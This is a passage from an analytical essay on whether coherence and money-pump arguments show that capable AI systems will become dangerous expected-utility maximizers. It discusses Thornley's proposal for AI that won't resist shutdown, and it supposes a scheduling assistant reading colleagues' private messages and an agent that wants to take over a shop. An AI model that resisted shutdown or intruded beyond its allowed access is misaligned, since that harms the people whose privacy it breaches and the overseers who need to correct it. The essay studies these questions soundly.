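and the second requires 0.45 × u($5 million) > 0.5 × u($1 million), which is the same inequality reversed. No utility function satisfies both.

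Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether such a person gets to play. If he plays, a switch determines whether he gets $1 million for certain (A) or a 90% chance of $5 million (B). The switch starts at A. Before the toss, A gives him a 50% chance of $1 million and B gives him a 45% chance of $5 million. He prefers B, so he pays a cent to move the switch. If the toss lets him play, he now prefers the certain million and pays another cent to move the switch back. If it doesn't, he gets nothing and has still spent a cent. In either case he would have been better off leaving the switch at A.

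Yudkowsky offers these as illustrations of theorems, not as proofs. He also grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation in complicated problems. But he suggests that a very powerful AI might look coherent to us because we couldn't spot its mistakes.

### Can foresight stop the pump?

If the diner knows in advance what all the offers are and that they stop as soon as she declines one, she can escape. She can see that she would swap onion for mushroom at the end, so accepting the onion means getting mushroom. She therefore pays for the pineapple and keeps it, which she prefers to her original slice.

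The philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes a pump that works even on people who plan ahead, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Applied to the diner, it begins with her mushroom slice and makes three offers in turn, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

1. Pay a cent and keep the mushroom slice.
2. Swap it for onion.
3. Swap it for pineapple.

She would accept the pineapple if the offers got that far. Refusing the onion would then mean getting pineapple, and since she prefers onion, she would accept the onion. So refusing to pay the cent means getting onion. She prefers mushroom to onion by more than a cent, so she pays for a slice she could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

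Gustafsson argues that rational agents must satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence. For continuity, he finds only something close to a money pump. He is asking what rationality requires, so he doesn't assume that anyone is likely to face a money pump's series of offers. The argument about AI is instead a prediction about what capable systems will be like, so it requires some reason to think they will satisfy these conditions.

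### Preferences with gaps

Another philosopher, Elliott Thornley, objects that no theorem shows that an agent that avoids dominated choices must maximize expected utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derives a utility function from completeness and the other axioms, without mentioning dominated choices. Yudkowsky refers readers who want the real argument to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which does concern dominated strategies but also assumes complete and transitive preferences.

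Suppose an agent prefers a mug with a dollar to the mug alone, but can't compare either one with a pen. It has the mug and the dollar. Someone offers it the pen in exchange for both, and then offers it the plain mug in exchange for the pen. The agent has no preference against either swap, so it might accept both and lose a dollar. But its preferences also allow it to follow a rule of never taking anything worse than an option it has already turned down, and so refuse the mug. It doesn't prefer the mug to the pen, so refusing doesn't leave it worse off.

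*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves that a more general version of this rule protects an agent from dominated plans, even under uncertainty. The proof assumes that the agent's preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference, and that the agent works backward from the end of the decision problem. The article responds to John Wentworth and David Lorell, who had argued that agents with incomplete preferences play dominated strategies.

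The same agent would fail a revealed preference test that combined choices from separate occasions. For example, it might choose the pen over the mug with the dollar one day and the plain mug over the pen another day. Nobody could reliably take the dollar from an agent that follows the rule, as long as the agent remembers what it turned down. A language model that starts every conversation afresh can't remember this, so it could lose the dollar from one conversation to the next.

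One reply is that the rule completes the agent's preferences in practice. An agent that has given up the mug and the dollar for the pen will keep refusing the plain mug, as if it liked the pen better. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* answers with the example of a hungry, thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, we can predict that it will eat hay, but either choice was acceptable to it at first. The article also proves that, for agents that keep discovering new options, the rule settles only a limited number of comparisons, so some gaps remain however many choices the agents make.

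Gustafsson would reject the rule because it depends on the past, and he thinks the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still get. He also holds that if an agent with rational preferences makes an irrational series of choices, at least one of those choices must be irrational. Neither swap seems irrational for an agent that can't compare a mug with a pen, so on these principles the agent's incomplete preferences are irrational. But even if he is right about rationality, a capable system could still follow the rule, so we can't predict that it must have complete preferences.

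Nate Soares, in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, agrees that immunity to money pumps isn't enough for an agent to have a utility function. The agent must also not pass up guaranteed gains. Suppose it refuses both to trade one mushroom for one pepper and to trade one pepper for two mushrooms. Accepting both trades would have left it with an extra mushroom. An agent with a fixed exchange rate wouldn't refuse both, because the first trade is attractive if a mushroom is worth less than one pepper, and the second is attractive if a mushroom is worth more than half a pepper.

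Wentworth points out that a market can refuse two trades that together would leave its members, Alice and Bob, richer as a pair. If Alice would bear the whole cost of one trade and Bob the whole cost of the other, each blocks the trade that would hurt them. Soares expects sufficiently smart traders to accept both trades and share the profit, and he expects very capable AI systems to take free resources too. He concedes that many existing systems are worse at taking guaranteed gains than at avoiding money pumps. The rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* also secures guaranteed gains if the agent plans for the possible offers, so Soares's point is strongest against agents that consider each offer only as it comes.

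### Gambles and plans

The argument for independence has a similar loophole. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) cites Peter Hammond's 1988 derivation of the axiom from two assumptions, that agents carry out their plans and that at each point they consider only what can still happen. Someone who violates the second assumption can pay a cent to move Yudkowsky's switch to B and then leave it there, because that was the plan. Someone else might foresee that he would move the switch back, and so never pay the first cent. Neither loses two cents, though both still have the preferences that violate independence. Gustafsson thinks sticking to a plan this way runs into problems once somebody spells out the details.

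Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* proposes training AI systems to have incomplete preferences, so that they will be useful but won't resist being switched off. Such training might not last if capable agents had to have complete preferences.

### A push of unknown strength

AI Impacts defends a weaker claim, that agents with preferences face some pressure to become more coherent. An incoherent agent can lose things it values, which gives it a reason to change. For the agent to act on that reason, four things have to be true:

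- It can detect the incoherence.
- The likely losses are large enough to deserve attention.
- It responds to the losses by becoming more coherent, instead of concluding, for example, that losing money must be good.
- It can change its own preferences.

The pressure to become coherent may often be too weak to matter. An agent that keeps losing money to one trick could adopt a rule against that trick and leave its other preferences alone. Company boards that vote by majority can have circular preferences, as Condorcet showed, yet some run very profitable companies. Developers can also make a system more coherent from outside, but AI Impacts doubts that pressure for coherence adds much to their existing reasons for making the system do what they want.

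AI Impacts also expects a more coherent agent to pursue its goals more effectively. For example, an agent that sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen will, if it becomes coherent, more likely settle on a rate of about twelve than develop an unrelated desire. It will want roughly what it wanted before and waste less. Similarly, a company that keeps switching between three chief executives with different plans gets less done than it would under any one of them.

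According to this argument, an agent that already cares about something will pursue it more efficiently as it becomes more coherent. If what it cares about is harmless, the agent becomes more efficient and remains harmless.

### What a GARP result adds

A GARP test gives evidence about coherence without relying on money pumps. If a system's choices satisfy the axiom, we have observed it choosing consistently and don't have to argue that capable agents will become consistent. But this evidence covers only the bundles offered in the test, and the argument that a consistent AI system will pursue goals dangerously requires much more.

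An argument that a consistent AI system will pursue goals dangerously also needs the system to be coherent about gambles, for example. As *On The Independence Axiom* points out, a ranking of sure outcomes doesn't determine which risks an agent takes. Suppose one agent values *m* dollars at *m* and another values them at √*m*. Both always choose the larger of two certain sums. Offered either $40 or a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing, the first takes the coin toss, since its expected value of 50 is more than 40. The second takes the $40, which it values at about 6.3, over the coin toss, which it values at 5. A third agent might make the same choices between certain sums but violate the independence axiom whenever there is any risk.

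Testing small gambles helps only a little. Suppose one agent values every dollar equally, and another values each dollar equally up to $1,000 but has no use for more. They make the same choices among gambles with prizes of up to $1,000, so we can't tell from those choices which agent would take a risk to get $1 million.

Passing GARP also doesn't show that a system has an endless appetite. Afriat's construction produces a utility function that keeps rising with every extra apple, but that is a result of the formula used to build it. If we cap the function just above the highest utility in any of the budget sets, it still explains the same purchases.

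An agent may also care about something that the test never varies. Suppose two shoppers have the same taste in fruit, but one also wants to own the shop. They buy the same bundles at every budget, because no bundle includes the shop. We could only find out which of them would take over the shop by observing choices in which that was possible.

### Coherent and modest, or incoherent and harmful

*Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will…* points out that a utility function can depend on what an agent does as well as on the results. For example, an assistant that arranges meetings might get a utility of 1 if the meeting takes place and lose 10 if it does anything outside the calendar. It succeeds 99% of the time by staying within the calendar, but could succeed every time by reading colleagues' private messages.

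The assistant's expected utility is 0.99 if it stays in the calendar and 1 − 10 = −9 if it reads the messages, so it leaves them alone. Without the penalty, it would read the messages, because 1 is more than 0.99. It satisfies all four axioms in both cases. Even a small goal can give a maximizer a reason to intrude on others if nothing in its utility function counts against doing so.

The fourth step of the argument therefore depends on which utility functions AI systems are likely to have. *Instrumental Convergence?* describes Nick Bostrom's view that an AI could have any level of intelligence and still want only to make paperclips or dance the Macarena. If so, intelligence doesn't rule out modest goals like the assistant's. The case for danger needs evidence about what goals training produces, or an argument that most goals give an agent reason to take resources from others.

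An incoherent system can be dangerous too. For example, a fraud program might rather rob pensioners than shopkeepers, shopkeepers than students, and students than pensioners, but rather rob any of them than nobody. A rival could make it pay repeatedly to change targets, so it would waste money and perhaps rob fewer people than a coherent program would. But it would never choose to stop, because its preferences are inconsistent only about whom to rob.

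### Do violations show that language models are not maximizers?

Andrews reports that in *Sparks of Rationality*, language models often violated the expected utility axioms, and longer reasoning reduced the violations. He also cites Chadwick and colleagues (2025), who observed that models with inconsistent probabilities and circular preferences are open to guaranteed losses through bets and money pumps. Such systems might still maximize something, so the argument about dangerous maximizers might still apply to them.

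Violations rule out only a stable utility function over the options as the experimenter described them. To conclude that a model maximizes no stable utility function at all, researchers would also have to show that its choices among those options affected whatever it might be maximizing. Suppose a system maximizes only its estimate of its users' approval, and that estimate is the same whichever hypothetical fruit it buys. It is then indifferent among all the bundles and may pick at random. It would probably fail a demanding test, but only because the test didn't include users' approval.

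Researchers would also have to rule out misreading and changes of wording as causes of the violations, and repeat the test with the model set up as it is in practice, including any reasoning it normally does before answering. The size of the violations also matters. A system with a CCEI of 0.98 is not an exact maximizer, but a utility function might still predict most of what it does.

### Does rising coherence show that they are becoming maximizers?

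More capable models contradict themselves less often when they compare clearly different options. More decisive answers or fewer reading errors would each reduce contradictions without any change in a model's preferences, so this trend doesn't show that the process Yudkowsky described has begun, though some people may interpret it that way.

This reading holds only if the same utilities explain a model's choices across different wordings, longer menus and gambles, including gambles with much larger stakes. The utilities would also have to affect what the model does when it isn't answering questions about preferences. Zhou and Ackerman's writing contests are evidence against that, at least for effort, because models didn't produce better work for prizes they ranked highly.

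A model that passed all these tests might still resemble the assistant that stays within its calendar. To connect coherence with danger, researchers would need to check whether a model breaks a rule or harms somebody to get an outcome it ranks highly, and whether it does so more often for outcomes it ranks higher.

If developers start to penalize violations during training, as Andrews proposes, consistency scores should rise regardless of the models' goals. Rising scores would then be weaker evidence that models were becoming more coherent under the kind of pressure that AI Impacts describes.
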